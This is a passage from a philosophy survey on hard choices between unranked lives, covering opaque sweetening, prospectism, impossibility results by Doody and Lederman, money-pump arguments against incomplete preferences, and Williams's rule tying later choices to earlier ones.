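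In his example, one box holds a voucher for a ski holiday and another holds a voucher for a beach holiday, with a coin flip having decided which voucher went in which box. One of them, the sweetened box, also contains $20. A person can either pay $2.50 for the sweetened box or roll a die for free. If the die shows 1, she gets the plain box, and otherwise she gets the sweetened box. Prospectism requires her to pay. Both options give an even chance of each holiday, but paying adds $17.50 for certain, while the die adds $20 with a chance of 5/6, which averages about $16.67.

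If the die shows anything but 1, she gets the same holiday either way, so paying wastes $2.50. If it shows 1, letting the die decide gives her a holiday that she doesn't think is worse than the one she could have paid for. She therefore knows that letting the die decide is never worse and is very likely to be better. There is no matching reason to pay, whereas the reason for taking the left box is matched by a reason for taking the other one.

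Lederman describes a more extreme case, which does not depend on how outcomes match up with the coin. Translated into lives, it compares getting a life that scores 5 on both functions for sure with taking a gamble. The gamble has a 52% chance of giving C, which scores 4 on both, a 24% chance of giving a life that scores 13 and 1, and a 24% chance of giving one that scores 1 and 13. Its expected score is 5.44 on each function, so every precisification ranks it higher. Yet it gives a determinately worse life more than half the time, and never a determinately better one.

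This need not be a serious problem for prospectism. A bet with a 40% chance of a large prize can be a good bet even though it usually loses, and on each precisification one of the two rarer lives is a large prize. Still, the gamble never produces a determinate gain, whereas winning an ordinary bet does.

### The case for the right box from the Sure-Thing Principle

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly against judging gambles state by state. They add a third box, *swapped left*, which contains B on heads and A on tails. The right box is better than swapped left however the coin lands, so if a person should be indifferent between left and swapped left, she should prefer the right box to the left one. A defender of Competitiveness denies that she must be indifferent, because however the coin lands, she neither has a preference between A and B nor is indifferent between them.

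They derive the indifference from three assumptions:

- **Transitivity**: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.
- **The Sure-Thing Principle**: if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, one may ignore those states when comparing them.
- **Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference**: if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect a person cares about, she doesn't mind which side of a fair coin yields which.

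Let W be a wretched life that scores −1 on both functions, and so is worse than both A and B. By the third assumption, a person doesn't mind which side of a coin yields A and which yields W, and the same is true of B and W. Now suppose there are three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | W |
| 2 | W | B | A |
| 3 | B | W | A |
| 4 | B | A | W |

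Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping W with A or B between two states. She should be indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity she should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give W in state 3. Ignoring that state, she should be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2 and getting B in state 1 and A in state 2, which is the choice between left and swapped left.

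One could object that the third assumption is nearly the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that it covers only pairs that are fully comparable, where nobody had questioned this kind of reasoning, and that a person who rejects it must give up reasoning about chances almost entirely. They also deny that the argument tacitly assumes a common scale. A is better than W to the extent that a happy life is better than a wretched one, and B is better than W to the extent that an accomplished life is better than a wretched one, but it does not follow that either extent is larger. Some critics reject the Sure-Thing Principle because it forbids a common pattern of risk aversion that the economist Maurice Allais described, but rejecting it for that reason does not by itself support the left box.

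Lederman also argues that Competitiveness mishandles gambles in which only one kind of good varies. Suppose one coin toss fixes accomplishment at 4 and gives 0 happiness on heads and 8 on tails. For someone who values happiness linearly and is neutral about risk, this is exactly as good as C. A second toss fixes happiness at 5 and gives 2 points of accomplishment on heads and 8 on tails, so it is as good as a life that scores 5 and 5, which is determinately better than C. But the two tosses' outcomes are unranked on each side of the coin, so Competitiveness permits choosing the first toss. Hare developed a full statewise theory, *deferentialism*, which allows a different utility function for each state. It has stranger results. For example, it permits someone who cares about matchsticks and marbles to turn down a fair coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails,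 because she may count matchsticks for almost nothing if the coin lands heads and for almost everything if it lands tails.

### Doody's impossibility results

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody restates opaque sweetening as an inconsistency among four principles. Neutrality requires indifference between gambles that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Strict Dominance requires a person to prefer a gamble that is better in every state. Sensitivity to Sweetening requires someone who prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z to prefer X to Z. The Never Worse Principle is a version of Competitiveness. The three boxes prove the inconsistency. Neutrality requires indifference between left and swapped left, so Strict Dominance and Sensitivity to Sweetening together require choosing the right box, which conflicts with the Never Worse Principle.

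Doody thinks this result has limited interest, because anyone who finds the Never Worse Principle attractive already has reason to reject Neutrality, and the reverse. He therefore replaces both with principles that he considers less controversial:

- **Never Worse, Likely Better**: if an option is never worse than another and has a probability above 50% of being better, a person is not required to prefer the other.
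- **Orthogonal Equipoise**: if the outcomes of two options are ranked or tied in every state, and the probability-weighted sizes of their advantages are equal, a person should be indifferent.

These are also inconsistent when combined with dominance and the transitivity of preference and indifference. The proof uses the holidays and the die, and assumes that the person values money linearly and each prize independently of the others.

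| Option | Holiday | Extra money | Average extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the sweetened box | ski on heads, beach on tails | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| Plain box plus cash | beach on heads, ski on tails | $17 | $17 |
| Plain box plus a prize draw | beach on heads, ski on tails | $20.25 unless the die shows 1 | $16.88 |
| Let the die decide | plain box on a 1, otherwise sweetened box | $20 unless the die shows 1 | $16.67 |

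Doody first shows, without assuming Neutrality, that the person should be indifferent between the holidays in the two boxes. Suppose she holds the plain box's prospects and has two buttons. The first button moves the ski holiday from tails to heads, leaving her both holidays on heads and nothing on tails. She gains a ski holiday in one state and loses one in an equally likely state, so she should be indifferent. The second button moves the beach holiday from heads to tails, and the same reasoning applies. Pressing both buttons gives her the other box's prospects. Paying for the sweetened box is therefore 50 cents better than the plain box plus cash.

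The second and third options give the same holiday in every state, so only the money matters, and $17 is more than the draw's average. The third and fourth differ in which holiday she gets if the die shows 2 or more. The buttons show that she should be indifferent to that difference, and the draw pays 25 cents more. By transitivity, she is required to pay instead of letting the die decide, which contradicts Never Worse, Likely Better.

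He sees two promising ways out. A prospectist has to reject Never Worse, Likely Better and then explain why it seems right. Someone who wants to keep it should reject transitivity. She may then be open to a series of trades that leaves her worse off, although Martin Peterson has constructed a money pump against prospectism too. Anyone who accepts one of the rules discussed so far that imply unanimity must reject Never Worse, Likely Better.

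### A coin toss that beats a sure thing

In Lederman's puzzle, Mira loves marbles and matchsticks and would not prefer either of two trades to what she has. In one she gives up two marbles for four matchsticks, and in the other she gives up two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman asks whether she should prefer a coin toss between the trades. He notes that happiness and achievement could replace the marbles and matchsticks. If we add four to each of his numbers, Mira's present holdings become life C, which scores 4 and 4, and the trades become lives that score 8 and 2, and 2 and 8. The toss between them is worth 5 on each function, so it too beats C although neither of its outcomes does.

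Swapping the sides of the coin produces no gamble that beats C in either state, and stochastic dominance doesn't rank the toss against C at all. People who agree about the boxes can therefore disagree about Mira. The three principles in conflict are:

- **Negative Dominance**: one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
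- **Unidimensional Expectations**: a gamble whose outcomes differ in only one kind of good is exactly as good as its expected value.
- **Independence**: one gamble is at least as good as another if and only if this remains true when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third gamble.

Negative Dominance is weaker than Competitiveness. It allows a requirement to take the right box, because A+ is better than A, even though they occur on different sides of the coin. The proof below represents each life as a pair (happiness, accomplishment).

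1. An even toss between (8, 4) and (0, 4) is exactly as good as C, by Unidimensional Expectations. So is an even toss between (4, 8) and (4, 0).
2. By Independence, a gamble with a one-quarter chance of each of those four lives is also exactly as good as C.
3. Improve (0, 4) to (0, 8) and (4, 0) to (8, 0). The new gamble is better than C.
4. In the new gamble, (0, 8) and (4, 8) differ only in happiness and average (2, 8), while (8, 4) and (8, 0) differ only in accomplishment and average (8, 2). By Independence, the gamble is exactly as good as an even toss between (2, 8) and (8, 2).
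5. That toss is therefore better than C, though neither (2, 8) nor (8, 2) is. This contradicts Negative Dominance.

His companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), gives the formal proofs and needs weaker assumptions about linear value and risk.

Lederman considers both ways out and finds neither satisfactory. Giving up Negative Dominance means preferring a gamble for some feature of the gamble as a whole, since none of its prizes explains the preference. It can also make choices look odd. Under Maximality, for example, Mira may pick any of the three lives C, (8, 2) and (2, 8), yet she must prefer a coin toss between the last two to C. E-admissibility avoids this result because it forbids C when all three lives are available, but a similar problem arises with A, B and the compromise life D, since D is determinately better than a toss between A and B.

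Lederman proves that if we give up Independence, we can consistently accept Negative Dominance, Stochastic Dominance, and a principle that values a gamble at its expected value whenever all its outcomes are ranked against one another. A person who accepts these principles must take the right box but may keep C instead of tossing the coin. However, Lederman finds no explanation of why Independence should fail for somebody with no aversion to risk. Theories that allow risk aversion don't explain this, because they permit violations of Independence without requiring them.

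If betterness is vague, there is a better explanation for the failure of Negative Dominance. (8, 2) is better than C at any weight on happiness above 1/3, and (2, 8) is better than C at any weight below 2/3. So determinately, at least one of the two lives is better than C, though it is not determinate which. Negative Dominance then holds on every precisification, and fails only when "better" means "determinately better". Lederman sketches this explanation and thinks it makes the preference for the toss more palatable. He adds that it needs a defence of ranking gambles by expected value on each precisification, and that it does not help people who think betterness itself has gaps.

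### Two people and one coin

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears's *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) replaces Unidimensional Expectations and Independence with Personal Good, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everybody else equally good prospects.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first person A, second person B | first person B, second person A |
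| 2 | first person A+, second person A | both people B |

Gamble 2 gives the first person an even chance of A+ or B, while gamble 1 gives them an even chance of A or B. The second person's chances are the same in both, so Personal Good implies that gamble 2 is better. But apart from the small improvement from A to A+, each outcome of gamble 2 differs from each outcome of gamble 1 only by exchanging unranked lives. So no outcome of gamble 2 is better than any outcome of gamble 1, and Negative Dominance implies that gamble 2 is not better.

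The proof also assumes that the relevant gambles exist, that two outcomes are unranked if they differ only in giving one person one of two unranked lives, and that some small improvement or worsening leaves the unranked outcomes unranked. Tarsney and colleagues consider these assumptions hard to deny and conclude that we should reject many forms of incompleteness. The same proof works if B stands for never existing, which counts against views that treat populations of different sizes as incomparable. It also works for groups instead of individuals.

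Those who care about equality between the lives people end up with may reject Personal Good, which leaves no room for that concern. Others reject Negative Dominance. In Francis and Gustafsson's counterexample, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. For someone who values money and holidays linearly, the first job is better than the gamble in both respects, since the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Yet she may have no preference between the first job and either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance makes a fetish of overall rankings, because it depends on which outcomes are better overall and not on what is good about them.

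Lederman draws a more cautious conclusion from his own puzzle than the joint paper draws from its result. He suspects that "better" expresses one relation between lives and a different relation between gambles, so trouble with gambles is only modest evidence that lives are completely ranked. In a 2025 talk, *Pareto for the People*, he presented work with Jeremy Goodman that instead argues that in some pairs of situations, neither is at least as good as the other, even if individual levels of well-being are completely ranked.

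Tarsney and colleagues' argument targets gaps in betterness, and Broome's account has none. On every precisification, one of any two lives is better or they are equal. If the good of an outcome is the sum of the two people's scores, gamble 2 is worth 10.5 on both functions and gamble 1 is worth 10. Two people with A+ and A do better than two with A and B if the weight on happiness is above 0.45, and two people with B do better than two with A and B if it is below 0.5. So at every weight, at least one outcome of gamble 2 is better, as Negative Dominance requires. Someone who treats hard comparisons as vague can therefore accept both of the paper's main principles, while Raz and Chang have to give up one of them. But she must still choose the coin toss over C, and pay $2.50 instead of letting the die decide.

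## Sequences of permitted choices that end in a sure loss

When neither of two options is determinately better, maximality and E-admissibility both allow a person to take either. A series of such choices may lead to an outcome that no precisification favours. Suppose a guardian has arranged for a child to have life A+, which scores 11 for happiness and 1 for accomplishment. A dealer offers to replace it with B, which scores 0 and 10. If she agrees, he will offer to replace B with A, which scores 10 and 0.

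```
Holding A+, offered B
 ├─ refuse: the child has A+ (11, 1)
 └─ accept: holding B, offered A
      ├─ refuse: the child has B (0, 10)
      └─ accept: the child has A (10, 0)
```

A+ and B each score higher on one function, so both rules permit the guardian to accept B. The same is true of B and A, so both rules also permit her to accept A. If she accepts both offers, the child has one point less of happiness and one point less of accomplishment than at the start, and refusing either offer would have prevented this. Philosophers call such a series a *money pump*, because in the usual versions the person pays money to end up where she began. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces this one to Ruth Chang and names it after the *souring* it contains, which is a slightly worse version of an option, as A is of A+.

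### Whether she sees the next offer coming

If the dealer kept his second offer secret, the loss would do little to show that the guardian is irrational. Gustafsson counts a pump as evidence of irrationality only if the person knows the whole set-up in advance, since anyone can lose to a dealer who knows more than they do.

Knowing the set-up doesn't help a person who judges each offer as if it were the only one. Aiming from the start for the best available result doesn't help either. Both rules reject only A among A+, B and A, so the guardian may aim for B and accept the dealer's opening offer. Once she holds B, the only lives left are B and A, and both rules now permit A.

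A more careful person would use *backward induction*, which means predicting her choice at the last offer and taking it into account earlier. Here it gives no definite prediction, because at the last offer she is permitted either to keep B or to take A. She could instead estimate the probability *p* that she would take A. Accepting B is then a gamble with an expected score of 10*p* for happiness and 10(1 − *p*) for accomplishment. A+ always beats this gamble on happiness, but beats it on accomplishment only if *p* is above 0.9. So unless she is more than 90% sure that she would take A, both rules still permit her to give up A+, even though she can foresee that she may end up with A.

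Gustafsson defends a stricter kind of foresight, *precautionary backward induction*. Under this rule, it is irrational to choose an option if later choices that are not irrational might lead from it to something worse than the alternative might lead to, and the alternative carries no such risk. Giving up A+ might lead to A, which is worse than A+, while keeping A+ cannot lead to anything worse than A or B. The guardian must therefore refuse the dealer's first offer.

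### Swapping only for something better

According to a note in Peterson (2015), *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, Nicolas Espinoza proposed a simpler remedy in an unpublished paper, one that requires no foresight. A person should swap only if the other option is equal in value or strictly better. A guardian who follows this rule keeps A+, because B is not determinately better. More generally, if each swap leaves her with something at least as good as what she gave up, no series of swaps can leave her with something worse than she started with.

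But she can also lose by refusing. Suppose she starts with A. The dealer offers B, and will offer A+ only to someone who has accepted B.

```
Holding A, offered B
 ├─ refuse: the child has A (10, 0)
 └─ accept: holding B, offered A+
      ├─ refuse: the child has B (0, 10)
      └─ accept: the child has A+ (11, 1)
```

B is not determinately better than A, so the cautious guardian refuses it and is never offered A+. The child gets A, although accepting both offers would have secured a life one point better on both functions. In this *sweetening pump* the cautious rule does worse than maximality, because it requires her to refuse B and so guarantees the loss, while maximality lets her either accept or refuse it.

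Foresight doesn't help a guardian who follows the cautious rule. If she knows that accepting B would lead to an offer of A+, she can also predict that she would refuse A+, since it is not determinately better than B. She would therefore expect to end with B, and her rule gives her no reason to choose that. If she ignored this prediction and accepted B in order to get A+, she would still refuse A+ and keep B.

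A defender of caution could reply that people with complete rankings also miss bargains in this way. Someone who refuses to trade a good car for a poor one may not know that the next dealer would have exchanged the poor one for an even better car. This reply is fair if the offer of A+ would come as a surprise, but not if she knows about both offers, because a person with a complete ranking who knew about both would accept the poor car to get the better one.

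Precautionary backward induction handles the sweetening pump correctly. Accepting B can lead only to B or A+, neither of which is worse than A, while keeping A forgoes the chance of A+. So the guardian must accept B. Another oddity of the cautious rule is that it depends on what she happens to hold. Offered a choice between A and B, a guardian must keep whichever she already holds. The rule gives no guidance to a donor whose box of goods is not yet at either charity.

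### Elga's two bets

In Elga's argument about bets, the loss also comes from refusing offers. He offers someone two bets, one immediately after the other, on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. She knows about both bets in advance, gains no evidence between them, and cares only about money, valuing each dollar equally. Her probability for H covers the whole range from 10% to 80%.

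| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet on H | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bet against H has a positive expected value if the probability of H is below 60%, and the bet on H has a positive expected value if that probability is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability for H will therefore want at least one of the bets. Her probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%, so each bet is favourable on some of her probability functions and unfavourable on others. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to each offer separately, allow her to refuse both bets and miss a certain gain of 5. The cautious rule requires her to refuse both.

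Elga claims that it is irrational to refuse both bets, not that a person must accept both, since someone confident of rain does better with only the bet on rain. He admits that he has no further argument for this claim and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly. Elga reports that Levi accepts that a person may refuse both. Levi thinks she has no obligation to use the same probability function in two decisions, and that such an obligation would make her judgments too rigid over time. Elga also quotes the comment by Teddy Seidenfeld, a statistician and philosopher, that "cowards may be rational". Seidenfeld was responding to General George Marshall's reputed definition of a coward as someone who won't take either side of a bet even at favourable odds.

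A simple rule that never refuses both bets is to evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range, 45%. The bet against H is then worth $3.75 and the bet on H is worth $1.25, so she accepts both. Elga objects that this rule also values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. He sees no reason why evidence too limited to determine a probability should determine a price. He also rejects rules that make a later choice depend on an earlier one, and concludes that a perfectly rational person has a single, precise probability function.

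The same numbers apply to well-being, with the weight on accomplishment in place of the probability of H. Suppose the child's present life scores 20 on both functions. The dealer offers a change that raises happiness by 15 points and lowers accomplishment by 10, then one that raises accomplishment by 15 and lowers happiness by 10. Refusing both changes leaves the child five points lower on each function than accepting both would.

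Under precautionary backward induction, the guardian must accept whichever change the dealer offers first, although she could have refused that change if it had been the only offer. If she refuses it, she might end with no change at all, which is worse than the two changes together. If she accepts it, nothing she might end with is worse than anything she could have had by refusing. The dealer can therefore decide which change she must accept by choosing the order of the offers.

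### Peterson's pump and Kaivanto's vote

Peterson uses his pump to argue against prospectism. In the riskless form discussed in Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016), that rule amounts to E-admissibility with a set containing every complete ranking that fits the person's preferences. The pump begins like the dealer's, with a swap from A+ to B and another from B to A. The person can then pay a small fee to exchange A for A+, and since she prefers A+, she pays. She ends up with what she started with, minus the fee. Peterson concludes that we should reject any theory that permits choices a person knows in advance will lead to a sure loss.

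She could also repeat these swaps. If each round costs her half a point on each function, then after twenty rounds the child's life has gone from 11 and 1 to 1 and −9, and both rules have permitted every swap. The loss has a limit, because the rules forbid exchanging B for a version of A that scores lower than B on both happiness and accomplishment. A person can lose more before the rules forbid a swap when the admissible functions are more varied.

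Kaivanto replies by treating each possible complete ranking as a vote. If the chooser knows only that A+ is better than A, three strict rankings of the three options are possible. The Borda count, a voting method, gives an option two points for each ranking in which it comes first, one for each in which it comes second and none when it comes last.

| Life | Points if A+ is first and A last | Points if B is first and A last | Points if A+ is first and B last | Total |
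|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A person who follows the totals keeps A+, so the money pump never starts. Kaivanto adds the conditions that the person must not change voting methods between offers and that neither the method nor its way of breaking ties may involve chance.

These conditions aren't enough if the vote covers only the two lives in the current offer. A+ and B then have only two possible rankings, one in each direction, so the vote is a tie, and the same happens with B and A. Someone who always accepts the dealer's offer when there is a tie never chooses at random, yet she completes the pump. To be safe, she has to vote on all three lives together, which requires knowing about the later offer. The result also depends on which lives are included. B beats A by 3 to 1 only because including A+ lowers A in the rankings. If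 we add B+, there are six possible rankings, and A and B tie by symmetry.

Kaivanto also claims that the vote gives her better than even odds of picking the option with the higher utility. Kaivanto adapts a puzzle in which someone sees one of two hidden numbers and must guess whether it is the larger. She can guess correctly more than half the time by picking a random threshold and guessing "larger" if the number is above it, because the threshold will sometimes fall between the two numbers. In Kaivanto's version A serves as the threshold, since a ranking that places A above B must also place A+ above B. The argument is good if she has definite preferences that she hasn't yet discovered, which is how Kaivanto describes her task. But if it is indeterminate whether A+ is better than B, there is no correct answer for her to find. The vote also fails the small-improvement test, because it requires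 her to choose A+ over B however small the sweetening.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the souring pump would be a poor way for a dealer to make money, because the person may stop at B, and the dealer has then merely exchanged one life for another. He wants a pump in which a person with incomplete preferences *must* take the step that leaves her worse off. Pumps against circular preferences already force such a step. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes one against a person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. She holds X, and the dealer offers her X minus a fee, then Y, then Z. Accepting any offer ends the series. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers Z to X. At the middle offer she is therefore choosing between Y and Z, and takes Y. At the first offer she is choosing between X minus a fee and Y, so she pays the fee, though she could have kept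 X by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson calls an unranked pair in someone's incomplete preferences a *preferential gap*, and he distinguishes gaps from indifference by stipulating that a gap survives some small worsening of one of the options. His argument for *completeness*, the requirement that there be no gaps, then uses these premises:

- **Unexploitability**: someone who knows the whole set-up should not end up paying for what she could have kept for free.
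- **Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity**: if a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
- **Decision-Tree Separability**: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point.
- **Rational Decomposition**: if a person's beliefs and preferences are not irrational but a series of her choices is, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
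- **Future-Choice Independence**: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person in fact does afterwards.
- **Backward induction**: at points that she can reach without choosing irrationally, she predicts her later choices and acts on the predictions.

He also assumes that such a pump is possible, and that its possibility is enough to show that the preferences behind it are irrational.

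In the souring pump, accepting both offers violates Unexploitability, so by Rational Decomposition at least one of the two acceptances is irrational. Exchanging B for A isn't irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer B to A, and A+ is by then out of reach and so, by Separability, has no bearing on the choice. The irrational choice is therefore the earlier one, giving up A+ for B. By Future-Choice Independence, that choice is irrational even if she would then keep B. Gustafsson calls the resulting requirement *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*. In the pump below, it has the same effect as precautionary backward induction.

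Precaution doesn't remove every permitted loss. Suppose a person must choose between two menus, one with a soured A and an unsoured B, and the other with an unsoured A and a soured B. Each menu has an option worse than one on the other, so precaution favours neither. Whichever menu she picks, she may then take the soured option, even though the unsoured version was on the other menu. But she may also take the unsoured option, so the loss isn't required.

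Gustafsson constructs a case in which precaution leads the person who follows it to a sure loss. In the version below, she holds A, which scores 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, and accepting any offer ends the series. A− and A−− are one and two points worse than A on both functions, and B− is one point worse than B.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
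| 1 | A− (9, −1) | offer 2 | must accept |
| 2 | A−− (8, −2) | offer 3 | either |
| 3 | B (0, 10) | offer 4 | must accept |
| 4 | B− (−1, 9) | keeps A (10, 0) | either |

She works backwards. At offer 4 she has a gap between B− and A, so she might take either. At offer 3, refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. Precaution requires her to accept B. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between A−− and B, where she has another gap. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything better than A−. So she must accept A−, though she could have kept A by refusing all four offers. If her gaps are wide enough, a dealer can add earlier rounds to make the loss larger.

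The loss depends on precaution as well as on gaps. Suppose she instead estimates the probability that she would take B− at offer 4. Refusing B at offer 3 is then a gamble between A and B−, and B is better than this gamble on both functions only if that probability is above about 0.91. Otherwise maximality permits her to refuse B. It also permits her to refuse A−, unless she is nearly certain that she would take A−− next.

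Precaution also has a hard case in a guardian who always settles gaps in favour of accomplishment and is certain that she will continue to do so. She holds A+, would like to swap it for B, and knows that she would then keep B. Precaution still forbids the swap, because taking A afterwards would not be irrational. Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumption about a person's beliefs, so her certainty about her own conduct doesn't undermine any step in it. Someone who thinks that it does must hold that breaking her usual practice would be irrational, which contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson's position is consistent, but the verdict is implausible enough to count as evidence against one of his premises.

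If the argument succeeds, it shows that the donor must rank the two charities, but not how. She could adopt any admissible weight on art, another donor could adopt a different one, and neither would be vulnerable to the pump. Elga similarly allows that the same evidence may permit several precise probability functions. So betterness could be indeterminate even if rational preferences must be complete. The donor would still have to give up her reluctance to let a small improvement settle the matter.

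Gustafsson denies that completeness is too demanding for limited minds. He compares a person to a calculator, which can work out any sum when needed without storing them all. The comparison fits someone who has not yet thought about the options better than someone who has compared the charities carefully and found that nothing determines how they rank.

### What a permitted loss proves

The dispute about permitted losses centers on three claims about the guardian in the souring pump, assuming that her beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational. The first is that accepting both offers is irrational. The second is that if a series of choices is irrational, some choice in it is irrational. The third is that neither accepting B nor accepting A was irrational. These claims cannot all be true, and each has critics.

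Gustafsson rejects the last claim, since on his view she should not have accepted B. Wlodek Rabinowicz has offered a counterexample to the middle one. Suppose a person's gap consists in being undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks B above A+ above A, and the other ranks A+ above A above B. Giving up A+ for B is right on the first ranking and giving up B for A is right on the second, but doing both is wrong on each. Only the combination would then be irrational. Gustafsson points out that the example assumes she judges each offer in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested amending it so that she is wrongly confident that she would keep B. Gustafsson answers that a prohibition on only the combination would never guide her away from completing it, because she can make only one choice at a time.

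One can also deny that accepting both offers is irrational. Rabinowicz suggested in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that rationality in action is a local requirement, not a global one. If so, a person needs only a good enough justification for each choice, and being open to exploitation need not show that she is irrational. Levi and Seidenfeld take a similar view of Elga's bets.

This is hard to accept if the person can see the whole series in advance. Suppose the guardian tosses a fair coin at each of the dealer's offers in the souring pump. She has a one-half chance of ending with A+, a quarter of B and a quarter of A, which gives an expected value of 8 for happiness and 3 for accomplishment. If she instead accepted B with a probability of one quarter and then always kept it, the expected values would be 8.25 and 3.25. Tossing a coin each time is therefore determinately worse, even before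 any coin has landed. Maximality permits it when applied to one offer at a time, but forbids it when applied to whole strategies. So if she settles gaps by chance, the mere possibility of a loss makes her strategy worse, and she has made a mistake even if she never suffers the loss.

The best opposing argument is that the person can avoid this loss without ranking A and B. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the souring pump is weak evidence against incomplete preferences, because she would not act against any preference by refusing either offer. A policy of never settling for something worse than an option she has already turned down would protect her from all pumps against completeness, and he argues that this policy never conflicts with her preferences if she foresees the offers. To show that the gaps in her preferences are irrational, a pump argument would have to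 show that such policies are unavailable or irrational. Gustafsson uses Decision-Tree Separability to do this, and he defends that premise by arguing that an option she can no longer have is a sunk cost.

Thornley disputes a claim in the AI safety literature that theorems prove an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing strategies that are worse than others available to it. He replies that the theorems usually cited do not cover such losses when preferences are incomplete, and that money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they rest on premises one can deny. He also distinguishes the philosophers' conclusion that rational agents *ought* to have complete preferences from the prediction the safety argument needs, that advanced artificial agents *will* have them. A loss that an agent is free to avoid gives little support to that prediction. The possibility of such a loss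 does show that maximality and E-admissibility, applied one offer at a time, are not enough to guide an agent through a series of offers.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks what makes the loss irrational. She argues that sure-loss arguments fail if the standard is the person's preferences over complete outcomes, and that their appeal comes from more basic desires, such as the guardian's desires for the child's happiness and accomplishment. By that standard, accepting both offers is a mistake because it leaves the child with less of each. But the guardian can avoid this mistake in several ways, including by departing from her usual preferences at the crucial moment. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements, including completeness, apply only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across different choices. A guardian without that desire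 could refuse B when she holds A+, accept it on another day when she holds A, and still avoid both of the dealer's pumps.

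## Rules that tie later choices to earlier ones

Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to one offer at a time, allow a person to end up with something determinately worse than she could have had. One remedy is to let her earlier choices limit her later ones. Several philosophers have developed such rules. Others object that past choices cannot make an otherwise acceptable option unacceptable.

### Alpha's investment and the buyback

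Williams develops his rule with Peter van Inwagen's case of Alpha and Omega. Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, and Omega leaves it. What happens inside is on the border between changes a person can survive and changes he can't. Alpha cares only about himself. To make Omega rich, he would have to give a broker about $100 that he had meant to spend on his farewell party.

Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to a longer life, +100 to riches and +10 to the party, which gives the payoffs for investing and refusing in the table below. If the machine simply gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But Alpha's survival is indeterminate rather than a matter of chance, and E-admissibility permits either choice.

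Now suppose that if Alpha invests, the broker then offers to refund half the money in exchange for cancelling the contract. The refund would pay for a mediocre party worth 5.

| What Alpha does | If he is Omega | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| Invests and keeps the contract | 100 | −100 |
| Refuses to invest | 10 | −90 |
| Invests, then accepts the buyback | 5 | −95 |

Once Alpha has invested, accepting the buyback is better than keeping the contract if he isn't Omega, so E-admissibility permits it. If he accepts, he ends up five points worse off on both precisifications than if he had refused to invest, because he has paid $50 for nothing.

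Two permissible acts can form an impermissible combination. Williams mentions that a person may be free to date either of two people but not both at once. Alpha's case is stranger because his acts come one after the other. The rule permits him to accept the buyback even though he already knows that he has invested.

### Random choice and the scoreboard

Under Williams's rule *Randomize*, an agent chooses at random among the E-admissible options, and each option's chance equals the share of precisifications that favour it. Alpha therefore has an even chance of investing. If he then makes a second, independent random choice about the buyback, he has an even chance of accepting it, so he suffers the sure loss in a quarter of cases.

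Choosing at random differs from choosing to toss a coin. Williams regards the first as a way of choosing, like choosing quickly or confidently. If two cupcakes look equally good, people sensibly advise just picking one. They don't mean that tossing a coin would be better, since the toss would only be a third option as good as the other two. The difference matters more for Alpha, because E-admissibility forbids him to toss a coin.

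The simplest repair is to judge whole courses of action, permitting a course if and only if it is the best one available on some single precisification. Investing and then accepting the buyback is best on neither precisification, so Alpha may not do both. He could still have an even chance of investing if he picked a precisification at random at the start and kept to it. But this rule requires him to choose a plan for every offer he might ever get. Only an imaginary "hyperplanner" could do that, and Williams thinks advising ordinary people to do it is as useless as advising them to hit a bullseye from twenty metres.

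He therefore breaks the rule into steps that a person can take one at a time:

1. Alpha starts with a list of all the precisifications, which Williams compares to a scoreboard.
2. After each act, he crosses off every precisification on which that act was not permissible.
3. A later act is *dynamically permissible* if it is best on at least one precisification still on the list.
4. If this leaves several acts, he chooses among them at random, with chances that match the shares of the remaining precisifications.

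If Alpha invests, he rules out the precisification on which he isn't Omega. On the remaining one, keeping the contract is worth 100 and the buyback is worth 5, so he must refuse the buyback.

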